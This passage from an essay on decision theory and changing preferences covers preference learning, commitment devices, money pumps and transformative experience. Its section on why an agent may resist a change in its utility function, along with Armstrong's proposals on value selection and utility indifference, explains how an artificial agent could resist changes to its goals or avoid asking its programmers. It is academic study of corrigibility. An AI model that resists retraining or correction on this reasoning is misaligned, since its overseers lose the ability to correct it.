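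The subjects may not have had these rankings before they arrived, because a person can become perfectly consistent without starting from a ranking. Suppose someone has no preference among three lotteries P, Q and R, and tosses a coin for each pair. Two of the eight possible sets of choices are cyclic, so she will violate transitivity 25% of the time. If she instead remembers her answers and tosses a coin only when they don't already imply a choice, she will never violate it. For example, once she has chosen P over Q and Q over R, she chooses P over R without tossing. She can then repeat this ranking consistently, although different tosses could have put R first. Ariely and colleagues make the same point about consumers, who may satisfy transitivity only because they remember earlier choices and try to match them.

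To exclude this explanation, we would need to know whether people who see the questions in a different order reach the same ranking. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave everyone the first 15 decisions in the same order and repeated that order for the last 15. This made the comparison between the two rounds fair, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much the final rankings depended on which questions came first.

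At the end of the experiment, subjects who had chosen differently between the same two lotteries in the first and last rounds had to say which they now preferred, without being told which choice had come later. In 71% of cases they named their last choice, in 25.5% their first, and in the rest they did not know. Dohmen and Gerasimou take this as a sign that people were learning their preferences during the experiment. The result suggests the later choices were not just careless. But we would expect the same answers from people who had formed a preference during the experiment, and Dohmen and Gerasimou leave open whether the preferences were discovered or constructed.

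Some subjects are more likely than others to have had a ranking from early on. About 26% made all 75 decisions in line with a single ranking, if we count a person who alternates between two lotteries as indifferent between them. More than half of this group would have looked irrational without that allowance, so an observer who ignores indifference can mistake a stable ranking for an unstable one.

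The people who declined to choose may have had gaps in their preferences that they did not fill. Their share stayed between 15% and 16% in every round, although declining could cost them money. Dohmen and Gerasimou relate this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two kinds of incomplete ranking. A ranking is tentatively incomplete if more thought or information might complete it, and assertively incomplete if the person holds that two options cannot be ranked. If the gaps were tentative, we would expect repetition to close some of them. But the subjects declined most often when the two lotteries had awkward probabilities, such as 62.5%, and low expected prizes, so some may have thought the calculation was not worth the effort.

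### Values that form during an analysis

Decision analysts often assume that their clients' values are incomplete. Lawrence Phillips, who advised organisations on decisions, proposed in 1984 that analysts should aim for a "requisite" model, one just detailed enough to resolve the problem. The decision-makers build it with the analyst, compare its results with their intuitions, and revise one or the other wherever they feel uneasy. They stop when the model no longer gives them new intuitions about the problem.

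The student choosing between medicine and physics could work in this way. Her first table gives physics 6 and medicine 5, and the result makes her uneasy. She realises that she left out how much she wants to live near her family, and the medical school is close to home. When she adds this, medicine scores higher. She may have remembered something she always wanted, or she may have decided only now how much it matters. The difference does not matter for Phillips's purposes, because he does not judge the model by how well it matches a ranking she had at the start.

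This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the client's unease is an imperfect guide to when to stop. It can fade because she is tired, because the analyst is persuasive, or because she has kept adding considerations until she liked the result.

"Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", a 1991 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, contrasts two extreme views of how people answer questions about their values. In the first, people already know what they want on almost any question, so an interviewer need only ask clearly and avoid influencing them. In the second, people have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. If the interviewer stays silent, they will answer hastily and leave out things they care about. The interviewer should therefore suggest several ways of looking at the problem, though the suggestions may give people values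 they didn't have before.

If he is right that the answer varies with the question, the proper role of a decision method varies too. A student who has lived near her family all her life may only need help reporting how much that is worth to her, but she probably needs help forming a view about careers she has never tried.

### Whether economics courses make students selfish

A course in a decision method might also change what people value outside the examples it uses. Researchers have mostly studied this in economics students, who learn to analyse people as utility maximisers and often work through examples in which everyone cares only about money.

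In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that economics students defected about 60% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 39% for other students. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers also asked students at the beginning and end of a term what they would do in situations such as finding a lost envelope of cash. Students in a microeconomics course that emphasised game theory moved further towards dishonest answers than students in an astronomy course.

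The difference in the prisoner's dilemma may arise because selfish people are more likely to choose economics. The answers about the envelope are better evidence that teaching has an effect, since they come from the same students at two times. But the students chose their own courses, and they only said what they would do. A student might also answer differently after becoming more cynical about other people, without caring less about them.

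Researchers have since tried to separate selection from teaching by following students' behaviour over time. In 2003, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied donations to two social funds at the University of Zurich and attributed the lower generosity of economists to selection. In 2011, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose used records of donations by students at the University of Washington. They also found that less generous students chose to major in economics, and that studying it made no further difference to their giving. But students from other subjects became less likely to give after taking economics courses.

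In 2021 Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles compared changes among students taking four intermediate microeconomics courses with changes among students who were not taking them. They measured the students' concern for others with experiments, and found that the courses, whatever their content, had no discernible effect on self-interest or on how selfish the students believed other people to be.

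These studies support selection more strongly than teaching. A single course probably has little effect on people who have already chosen economics, though the result for other students in Washington is consistent with a modest effect. None of the studies isolates the effect of expected utility theory, which does not require anyone to be selfish. The student's utilities can give her patients' welfare as much weight as she likes. If an economics course did make her care less about them, the cause would probably be its examples or the way it portrays other people, rather than the axioms.

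### Judging a method by values it helped to form

Suppose a woman takes a course in decision theory, changes her answers to Allais's problem and is glad of the change. Her approval is weak evidence that the course improved her choices, because the course may have produced the approval too. A different teacher might have persuaded her that certainty deserves special weight, and she might have been just as glad about that. But if we ask her before the course whether the change would be an improvement, we rely on the preferences that the course is supposed to correct.

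Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. The person may misunderstand her options or their consequences, fail to find the option that best serves her aims, or have the wrong aims. They doubt that anyone could prove the last. If a person understands her options perfectly and picks the best one by her own criteria, it is hard to say what evidence could show that she should have used other criteria.

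They also compared three methods of detecting poor choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One pattern they studied was the common ratio effect, a violation of independence in which people prefer a safer lottery to a riskier one but switch when the chance of winning each one falls by the same proportion. Looking for misunderstandings gave no reason to call this pattern a mistake. Comparing it with people's errors in similar tasks without risk suggested that it was a mistake. Asking people how confident they were suggested instead that people who didn't show the pattern were making a mistake.

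Bernheim and colleagues then found that the resemblance to riskless tasks largely disappeared among people who understood that those tasks involved no risk. Low confidence was also a poor sign of error, since people often reported it because they were nearly indifferent or feared bad luck. These findings leave little support for the view that the common ratio effect is just a mistake. But the search for misunderstandings also missed many plainly wrong choices in the riskless tasks, so we can't conclude that the effect is a genuine preference either.

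Some decision theorists try to avoid this circularity by arguing that inconsistent preferences can lose a person money. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the lottery she started with and less money. But she wanted each exchange when she made it, so to regard the result as a loss, she has to give her preference for more money priority over the preferences that led her to trade. Most people would do so without having studied decision theory, so the argument does not rely only on values that the method created. It has less force against A and D, because those answers do not form a cycle.

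Another reply accepts the circularity but requires the circle to include enough of a person's principles and judgements. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a process, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, with neither taking automatic priority. She may drop D because she finds independence compelling, or reject independence because she remains convinced of both A and D. Because she can reject a decision method in this way, the method is not judged only by its own standards. However, the two repairs of the Allais choices show that a person may be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and she may settle on the one closer to her starting views.

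The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls a way of choosing irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing it analysed. With Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, he later called a choice subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that she is wrong to make it. By this standard, A and D may be rational for Allais and irrational for Savage. The definition has the advantage of not positing a hidden ranking, but it makes a person's rationality depend on who has argued with her and how well. We should therefore trust a revision more if she has heard strong arguments on both sides and would have made the same revision had she heard them in the other order.

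There is a further difficulty if she comes to value the method itself. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the opposite case in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*. An agent likes apples, but likes even more *not* to maximise expected utility, and has to choose between an apple and a banana. Suppose the apple is worth 1 to her and defying the theory is worth 2:

- If only the apple maximises expected utility, the apple is worth 1 and the banana 2, so the banana is better.
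- If only the banana does, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 0, so the apple is better.
- If both do, the apple is worth 1 and the banana 0, so the apple is better.

Each assumption contradicts itself. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility. Few people have this desire, but it is a counterexample to the idea that decision theory can accommodate any values.

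Suppose a convert to decision theory is choosing between an apple and a banana. She gives the apple a value of 1, the banana 0, and maximising expected utility 2. If choosing the apple maximises expected utility, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 0. If choosing the banana does, the banana is worth 2 and the apple 1. Both assignments are consistent, so her desire to maximise could justify either choice, even the fruit she does not otherwise want. An analyst can avoid this problem by leaving that desire out of the decision table and treating it as a reason to use the table. The utilities then have to come from the other things she cares about.

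## Planning when you expect your preferences to change

Suppose a hospital offers the student a free placement before she has to choose between medicine and physics. The placement would show for certain whether she is suited to clinical work. But she knows from older students that everyone who takes it comes back wanting to be a doctor, suited or not. She currently values a medical career at 10 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and a career in physics at 6. The placement would raise the 0 to 8 and leave the other values unchanged, so she would choose medicine whatever she found out.

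| Plan | Result if suited | Result if not suited | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the placement and study physics | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take it and study medicine regardless | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take it and act on what it shows | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The student therefore expects to lose 1 unit by accepting free information, which Good's theorem would rule out if her utilities stayed the same. If *u* is her present utility function and *v* her later one, the placement is worth

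Σ P(eₖ) · EU_u(aₖ | eₖ), where aₖ is the act that maximises EU_v given eₖ

The proof requires each aₖ to maximise EU_u instead. If the student turns out to be unsuited, she will choose a career worth 0 by her present utilities over one worth 6. This has a probability of 0.5, so it lowers her expected utility by 3, and the information is worth only 2. The finding is true and she conditions on it correctly, so the loss doesn't come from an error in her beliefs. Medicine would be worth 9 on average by her later utilities, but she is planning by her present ones.

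### Naive, sophisticated and resolute plans

A naive planner chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. The naive student takes the placement expecting 8, but then studies medicine anyway and gets 5.

A sophisticated planner starts from the last choice and works backwards. She predicts what she would choose at that point, discards any plan she would not carry out, and picks the best of the rest. The sophisticated student discards the plan worth 8 because she would not carry it out after the placement. The remaining plans are worth 5 and 6, so she picks the one worth 6, which is to decline the placement.

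A resolute planner adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even if she would later prefer to abandon it. The resolute student takes the placement, acts on what it shows and gets 8, if she can keep to the plan.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), Strotz studied the first two methods in a model of saving and spending. He called people who fail to notice the conflict between their present and later preferences "spendthrifts", and the sophisticated method "consistent planning". The economist Peter Hammond analysed naive and sophisticated choice in 1976 with the example of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop but will not want to stop once he has tried it. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended resolute choice.

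In Strotz's model, preferences change merely because time passes. People give less weight to satisfaction the further away it is. Suppose someone gives full weight to satisfaction today, half weight to satisfaction a year away, and a weight of 0.4 to satisfaction two years away. She now prefers 15 units in two years to 10 units in one year, because 0.4 × 15 = 6 and 0.5 × 10 = 5. A year later, the 10 units are available immediately and the 15 units are a year away. She values them at 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10 units.

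Strotz proved that people in his model will always confirm their earlier plans only if the weight they give a future date falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for a delay of *t*. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach. He saw no reason why people should naturally weight dates this way, and supposed that most are taught as children to plan as if they did.

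The naive student mistakenly ignores something she knows about herself, but sophisticated planning demands a lot of foresight. Mistri observes in *Changing Preferences and Cognitive Processes* that economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming either that consumers' preferences are stable or that consumers know exactly how their preferences will change. Most people probably fall somewhere between the naive student and a consumer with perfect foresight.

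Naive and sophisticated planners sometimes act alike. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives two sets of conditions under which both kinds of planner choose the same plan for consuming a single good, and under which a utility function that never changes would also produce that plan. An observer could then explain their consumption without mentioning a change of taste.

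### What a commitment is worth

The sophisticated student could get 8 if she bound herself in advance. For example, she might ask the medical school to withdraw its offer if the placement shows that she is unsuited. She should be willing to give up as much as 2 units for this arrangement, the difference between 8 and the 6 she gets by declining. A naive student would gain more from it, because it would raise her result from 5 to 8. But she would give up nothing for it, since she expects to get 8 anyway.

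The arrangement is worth less to someone who might keep to her plan without it. If the student thinks she will act on the finding with probability *k*, the placement is worth 8*k* + 5(1 − *k*) = 5 + 3*k*. She should take the placement even without a commitment if *k* is above one third. If *k* is 0.8, the placement is worth 7.4, and a binding commitment would add 0.6.

She could also bind herself with a penalty, such as a deposit that she loses if she studies medicine despite being unsuited. If she is unsuited, she will prefer medicine to physics by 2 units after the placement, so a deposit worth more than 2 units would make her choose physics, and she would never lose it. A smaller deposit would be worse than none, because she would still study medicine and would lose the deposit half the time. If it were worth 1.5 units to her both before and after the placement, it would lower her expected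 utility from 5 to 4.25.

People do use commitment devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who keeps spending what she meant to save for retirement. She might join a scheme that automatically deducts part of her pay, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He adds that people should expect to regret a commitment at some point, because otherwise it would have had no purpose.

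Strotz sought to explain why people do not commit themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they also give something up to keep their options open. The student's arrangement would serve her badly if the physics department closed after the medical school had withdrawn its offer. She could allow for exceptions, but after the placement she would have a motive to find one that applied.

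### Acting against one's preferences

An objection to sophisticated choice is that the student ends up with 6 when she could have had 8 without anyone's help. The resolute plan is better than declining by her later utilities as well as her present ones. By the later ones, acting on the finding is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and studying physics without the placement is worth 6. If she is unsuited, she studies physics under both plans, and if she is suited, the resolute plan gets her into medicine.

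But once she has taken the placement and found she is unsuited, she can no longer decline it. She now has to choose between medicine, worth 8 to her, and physics, worth 6. Resolute choice requires her to study physics. The main objection is that she seems to have no reason to do something she does not prefer.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that a rational person follows the method of deliberation that best serves her concerns, even if another act would sometimes serve them better. They think this method includes keeping to plans she did well to adopt.

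In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Any payment would arrive hours before the time for drinking, and you would not have to drink to keep it. Since you would then have no reason to drink, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen hold that it is rational to form the intention and then drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against their theory.

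If the student kept to her plan, she would achieve something she used to want, whereas drinking the toxin achieves nothing that anyone wanted for its own sake. But she would have to act on a preference she no longer has, while the drinker's preferences stay the same. So someone who accepts that it is rational to drink the toxin might still doubt that the student should study physics.

Michael Bratman gives a different argument for keeping to plans. He holds that a rational planner considers how she will see things at the end of her plan, and normally avoids changes she will regret. This argument works well for the worker who keeps spending her savings, because she will regret it when she retires. It doesn't help the student if her new preference lasts, since years later she may be glad she broke her plan and became a doctor.

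In more recent work, Bratman suggests that a person in this position may be under rational pressure to change her current preferences to fit the plan. That would remove the conflict if she could do it, but the student has this problem because she can't choose what the placement will make her want.

She might instead care about keeping her resolutions. If keeping this one is worth more than 2 units to her after the placement, she will prefer physics even when she is unsuited, so she won't be acting against her preferences. But a sophisticated planner who knew this would also take the placement. Resolute choice differs from sophisticated planning only if the student keeps to her plan when, all things considered, she would rather not.

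The gain from 6 to 8 is a good reason to become someone who keeps her plans. It does not settle whether keeping a particular plan is rational when the time comes, because by then she can have the benefit of the placement without keeping the plan.

### Losing money through a series of trades

Some decision theorists object to changing preferences because a trader could exploit a person who has them. Suppose, leaving the placement aside, that the student already has a place to study medicine. She now values medicine at 5 and physics at 6. Over the summer, whatever she does, her value for medicine will rise to 7 and her value for physics will stay at 6. A trader can arrange for her to swap one place for the other, for a fee worth 0.1 to her per swap.

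- In June he offers to exchange her place in medicine for one in physics. She accepts, because physics minus the fee is worth 5.9 and medicine is worth 5.
- In September he offers to exchange it back. She accepts, because medicine is now worth 7, and the difference of 1 is more than the fee.

She ends up with the place she started with and has paid two fees. She would have done better to refuse both offers, whether judged by her June utilities or her September utilities.

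The trader can do this only if she fails to look ahead. Suppose she foresees in June that he will make the second offer and that she will accept it. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with medicine minus two fees, worth 4.8 by her June utilities, while refusing would leave her with medicine and no fees, worth 5. A sophisticated planner therefore refuses. She has to foresee both the change in her preferences and the September offer, because if she expected no further chance to exchange places, accepting in June would make sense.

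The trader also profits only once from a single change, so to keep collecting fees he needs a customer whose preferences go back and forth. Someone whose preferences run in a circle is more vulnerable, because he can charge her for the same series of trades again and again while her preferences stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in some versions of this scheme she loses money even if she correctly foresees every offer.

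Foresight can also cost the student money. Suppose she starts with a place in physics and knows that the trader will offer to exchange it for medicine in September. In June he offers to stay away if she pays him an amount worth 0.5. If she refuses, she will end up with medicine minus a fee, which is worth 4.9 by her June utilities. If she pays, she will have physics minus the payment, worth 5.5. A sophisticated student therefore pays to keep the place she already has. A resolute student would refuse both the June offer and the September exchange, and would keep her place without paying. The scheme works only if the student believes that the trader will keep his promise and has no cheaper way to bind herself.

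Losing money through such trades does not show that changing preferences are irrational. A couple who shared a bank account could lose money in the same way if one preferred medicine and the other physics, though neither need be irrational. The trades show that her June and September preferences conflict, but not which is at fault. Strotz likewise compared a person over time to a series of different individuals. He saw nothing plainly irrational in having preferences that conflict over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account when planning.

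In many experiments, subjects prefer a larger, later reward but switch to a smaller one when it is close at hand. The psychiatrist George Ainslie writes that no study has examined whether they change their answers after learning that they are inconsistent and could lose money through trades. Researchers have tested much more thoroughly how people respond to this kind of lesson when they choose between gambles.

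### Choosing what not to learn

The student declines the placement because it would change what she wants. People whose preferences will change anyway may also avoid information if they expect to overreact to it.

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) models a researcher who decides what to investigate and a decision-maker who acts on the results. The two give different weights to the facts that bear on the decision. In an extension, the researcher and the decision-maker are the same person before and after a possible change of preference.

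Suppose a woman could find out how secure her job is before she decides how much to save. If the news is bad, she now thinks she should save an extra £100 a month. But by the time she sets the amount she will be more anxious, and the same news will make her save an extra £250, which is £150 more than she now thinks right. If she never finds out and saves nothing extra, she will save only £100 too little, so she is better off not knowing. If the news would make her save an extra £150 instead of £250, she would save only £50 too much, and she should find out.

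In the model, the loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the ideal one. If *r* is the weight a person now gives to a fact and *d* is the weight she will give it when she decides, learning about that fact is worthwhile only if

(d − r)² < r², that is, if d is above 0 and below 2r

She therefore avoids learning about anything that will matter to her at least twice as much as she now thinks it should.

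An expected change also affects how she divides her effort between questions. Benkert and colleagues prove that she investigates like someone whose preferences will stay the same and who gives each fact a weight of √(r² − (d − r)²), or zero if the expression under the root is negative. This weight is lower than *r* whether she will overreact or underreact. So if the woman expects to overreact to news about her job but not her pension, she has a reason to spend more of her time investigating the pension.

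In the extension, Benkert and colleagues find that people who do not foresee the change in their preferences sometimes do better, judged by the changed preferences, than people who do. This happens when a fact comes to matter more. Someone who foresees the change learns less about the fact to avoid overreacting to it, and then knows too little about something she now cares about a great deal.

### Why an agent may resist a change in its utility function

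An agent that evaluates everything by its present utility function *u* will evaluate a change to *u* in the same way. If it acquires a new utility function *v*, it will start choosing the acts that are best by *v*. By *u*, these acts cannot be better than the ones it would otherwise have chosen, and they may be much worse:

max_a E[u(a)] ≥ E[u(a_v)], where a_v is the act that maximises E[v(a)]

The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, even if it doesn't value keeping *u* for its own sake. This is why the student declines the placement. By her present utilities, the change would lower the placement's value from 8 to 5.

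This argument assumes that an agent's utility function affects the outcome only through the agent's own choices, but other people may also respond to what the agent wants. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that he urges the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. The man's best option, judged by his original preferences, was to lose them for a while.

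There are other exceptions. If a smoker wants to lose her craving as well as stop smoking, her utilities already favour a change in what she wants. A student who hopes to be a good doctor may try to come to enjoy anatomy, because she will learn more if she does. An agent that is unsure of its utility function may welcome evidence about it.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that this last exception depends on how the agent evaluates its later acts. In a deliberately absurd example, an artificial agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should value baking cakes and a 50% chance that it should value causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right.

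If the agent judges everything by its present mixture of values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks which values are correct, it will do whichever act it is told is right, for an average value of 1. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it instead judges each act by the values it will have learned are correct, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

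The problem returns if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, so the agent again prefers not to ask. Armstrong proposes requiring the agent's probabilities for the candidate utility functions to pass the averaging test whatever the agent does, and conditional on any fact. An agent that met this condition and foresaw the answer would already be sure that cakes were right. But Armstrong says it is unclear how to build such an agent.

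### Making an agent indifferent to the change

Armstrong therefore also proposes an agent that has no reason to resist a change even when the change is not learning. When it receives a signal to switch from *u* to *v*, its utility function becomes

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

Here u → v means the signal gets through, u → u means something blocks it permanently, and C stands for constants left over from earlier changes. The signal passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, so the agent can calculate what it would have expected without the change. The formula subtracts the utility the agent expects under its new utility function, v, and adds the utility it would have expected under its old one, u. Before the switch, the agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the signal gets through.

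Suppose we give such an agent the student's present utilities and arrange for it to switch to her later ones during the placement. If the signal were blocked, it would act on the finding and expect 8. If the signal gets through, it will choose medicine regardless of the finding and expect 9 by its new utilities, so its adjusted total is 9 − 9 + 8 = 8. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal or causing it. The two added terms, −9 and +8, are the same for every act it could choose after the switch, so from then on it maximises *v*.

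This agent takes the placement because it values taking it at 8 and declining at 6. It then studies medicine regardless of what it has found, which is worth 5 by its original utilities. It ends up where the naive student does, even though it may foresee the change perfectly. The formula removes the agent's reason to resist the change, but the change still leaves the agent worse off by its original utilities.

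Armstrong proves a more general result of this kind. Suppose the agent can raise *u* by 5 now or by 6 later, but not both, and knows it will have switched to *v* before the later date. It will wait for the 6, but after the switch it will no longer care about *u*, so it will never raise *u*. For a tiny gain in what it values now, it will also sacrifice anything it will value only after the switch. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference, though he grants that it may be undesirable.

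The method also requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility. By design, it makes the agent indifferent only to changes that come through the approved signal, so that the agent still resists tampering. But the agent has no reason to keep the signalling mechanism working, and it might build other agents that lack one. Its designers would have to add a separate motive to protect the mechanism, and that motive could undo the agent's indifference.

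## Which preferences should count when a choice will change them

The student who declined the hospital placement judged every plan by what she wanted at the time. Now suppose there is no placement, but medical training itself would change her. She currently values a career in medicine at 5 and one in physics at 6. Becoming a doctor would raise her value for medicine to 9, while becoming a physicist would leave her values unchanged.

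The student's present preferences favor studying physics, but if she studied medicine, she would be glad of it for the rest of her life. Sophisticated planning doesn't settle whether her later preferences should also count, because a sophisticated planner predicts them only to satisfy her present ones. She may also wonder what the 9 is based on, since she has never been a doctor.

### Two problems in one choice

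In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends and relatives have all done it, and they say that it is fabulous but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that some real choices have the same structure, such as whether to have a first child or whether a person born deaf should get a cochlear implant.

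L. A. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person what something is like and the person could not have learned this any other way. An experience is "personally transformative" if it changes the person's core preferences. A transformative experience does both, and each part creates a separate problem for decision theory.

The first problem concerns knowledge. Paul's argument runs roughly as follows:

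1. To compare acts by expected utility, a person needs a utility for each possible outcome.
2. When she is deciding how to live, the utility of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her to live it.
3. She cannot know what an epistemically transformative experience is like until she has it.
4. So she cannot assign a utility to an outcome that includes one, and an act that might lead to it has no expected utility for her.

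The student has thought of life as a doctor but doesn't know what value to give it, which differs from awareness growth, where the person hasn't thought of the possibility at all. The argument also applies whichever way a person decides. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a choice based on imagining what it would be like to have a child is not rational, even if the person stays childless.

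The second problem remains even if she knows every number. Paul describes a person who loves her life without children and wants none. Let us suppose that all the research shows that people like her become far happier with their lives once they are parents. If she should maximise the utility she will have later, she should give up her present self for one with different wants. Paul thinks that rationality may then require a kind of self-alienation.

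A choice can involve an unfamiliar experience without changing the person's preferences, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, cannot know what it will taste like, but eating it is unlikely to change what she cares about. A woman who left the strict religious community she grew up in may know exactly what life there is like. If she expects that going back would restore her old values, she faces only the problem of changing preferences.

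### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is to stop asking how good an experience will be and ask instead whether one wants to find out. A traveller in Thailand who has tried pineapple but never durian can't choose between them by comparing their tastes, but she can order the durian because she enjoys discovering new things.

In her talk, Paul recommends this for choices where little is at stake. Her book *Transformative Experience*, published the same year, extends it to choices with more at stake. In Paul's view, a person deciding whether to become a parent should ask how much she values discovering what parenthood is like and who she would become. Paul calls the value of this discovery the "revelatory value" of the choice.

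Critics have objected that this solution fails Paul's own standard of authenticity. She holds that people should make such choices from their own point of view, by imagining the life in question, so she resists letting surveys of other people decide. But the wish to discover what parenthood is like does not come from imagining being a parent. If an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, a choice based on revelatory value is not authentic.

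Paul could relax the standard and require only that a person be directly aware of her own curiosity. But then Paul would have less reason to object to surveys, because someone who is directly aware of wanting contentment, and uses a survey to find out which life would bring it, is also acting on her own desire.

Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson raised a related objection in 2017. Paul sets aside values that do not depend on what an experience is like, such as moral values, but revelatory value seems to be one of these.

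Revelatory value is also hard to apply in practice. Extreme torture would teach most people something new, but they decline it because they are confident it would be terrible. To weigh discovery against the risk of a bad life, a person needs some estimate of how bad that life might be, and according to Paul's first argument, she cannot have one. Revelatory value also gives the student little help in choosing a career, because she has never been a physicist either.

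### Evidence about an unfamiliar life

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that someone can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Few people know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but people can still reasonably judge that they would hate it. Dougherty and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the value of an experience in advance.

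Other people's testimony can give someone a reason to choose an experience she has never had. Suppose a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives customers an experience that is new to them. Thousands have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. A newcomer has excellent reason to go in, although she has no idea what will happen to her.

Another way to judge an experience one has not had is to watch how others behave. Anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A person can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has disliked every salty, savoury food she has tried will probably dislike Vegemite. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some idea of how much he would value being a parent.

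Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would affect many ordinary decisions as well as a few large ones. For example, a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood, so someone who can't assign a utility to parenthood can't work out the expected utility of accepting the date.

They also suspect that the argument is appealing partly because of a more ordinary kind of ignorance. The student may not know whether she will love or dread her days on the ward. Decision theory is designed to handle this uncertainty about *which* experience she will have. Good probabilities may be hard to find when the evidence is thin or conflicting, but this is equally true of many choices that involve nothing new.

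In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew includes this uncertainty in the calculation by adding the agent's possible utility functions to the states of the world, much as adaptive utility theory does. The agent doesn't need to imagine any of the experiences, because she only has to assign probabilities to their possible utilities.

Suppose 70% of doctors who began with tastes like the student's value their work at 9, and the other 30% value it at 2. If she has no other evidence, medicine has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 for her. If she then finds that she has more in common with the unhappy doctors and lowers her probability of valuing the work at 9 from 70% to 50%, the expected value falls to 5.5.

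The student can also allow for dishonest reports. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* discusses the worry that parents are under pressure to say they value parenthood highly. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a doctor loves his work. A doctor who loves it will always say so, but one who doesn't will say so 40% of the time. If he tells her he loves it, the probability that he is telling the truth is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

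Paul replies that a choice based on other people's utilities is not authentic. She compares it to following a moral code or the customs of a group without sharing their values. Pettigrew answers that someone who chooses this way is using other people's utilities only as evidence about her own. If she learned that the people in a survey disagreed with her about everything else, she would stop relying on the survey, whereas someone who deferred to the majority would not. This is a good answer, because asking how well a medicine worked for others does not usually alienate people from their choice to take it.

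A person may not need to estimate what the experience will be like if it is only one of several things she cares about. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed in 2018 that she give each consideration a weight. Suppose her partner's wish for a child has a weight of 0.4, money 0.35 and the experience of parenthood 0.25. If her partner wants a child and the financial case is evenly balanced, having a child scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, however the experience turns out. Reuter and Messerli found that people often give the experience a low enough weight to choose without estimating it. But Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett objected in 2021 that people may give it a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

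Mathony and Messerli (2024), in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, tested whether imagination is especially unreliable for transformative experiences. They treated imagining a future life as forecasting how happy it would make a person, and compared results from earlier studies of such forecasts. On a poster about this work, they report that people overestimated the effect on their happiness by 0.705 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.696 for others. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was small enough that they treated the two figures as equivalent.

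These figures suggest that if forecasting errors of this size don't make ordinary choices irrational, they don't make transformative ones irrational either. They don't show that people forecast well. But two sets of forecasts can have the same average error even if individual forecasts are much less reliable in one of them. Happiness is also only part of what Paul means by the value of a life. A new parent might be exactly as happy as she expected and still care about quite different things.

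The first problem therefore seems to be a lack of good evidence, which is serious but familiar. Better evidence would not solve the second problem. Suppose every vampire recommends becoming one, and we believe that they are all sincere and that we would come to agree with them. Their preferences changed when they became vampires, so their testimony cannot settle whether we should be guided by those preferences now, before we have them.

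### Present preferences or later ones

The simplest answer to the second problem is that only present preferences count. Yoav Isaacs defended this view in 2020. He argues that a rational agent should maximise expected utility by her current probabilities and utilities, even if this means preventing her later self from getting what it wants. If rationality is a matter of choosing suitable means to one's ends, the student should study physics, because she has no reason to pursue the ends of a doctor she has not become.

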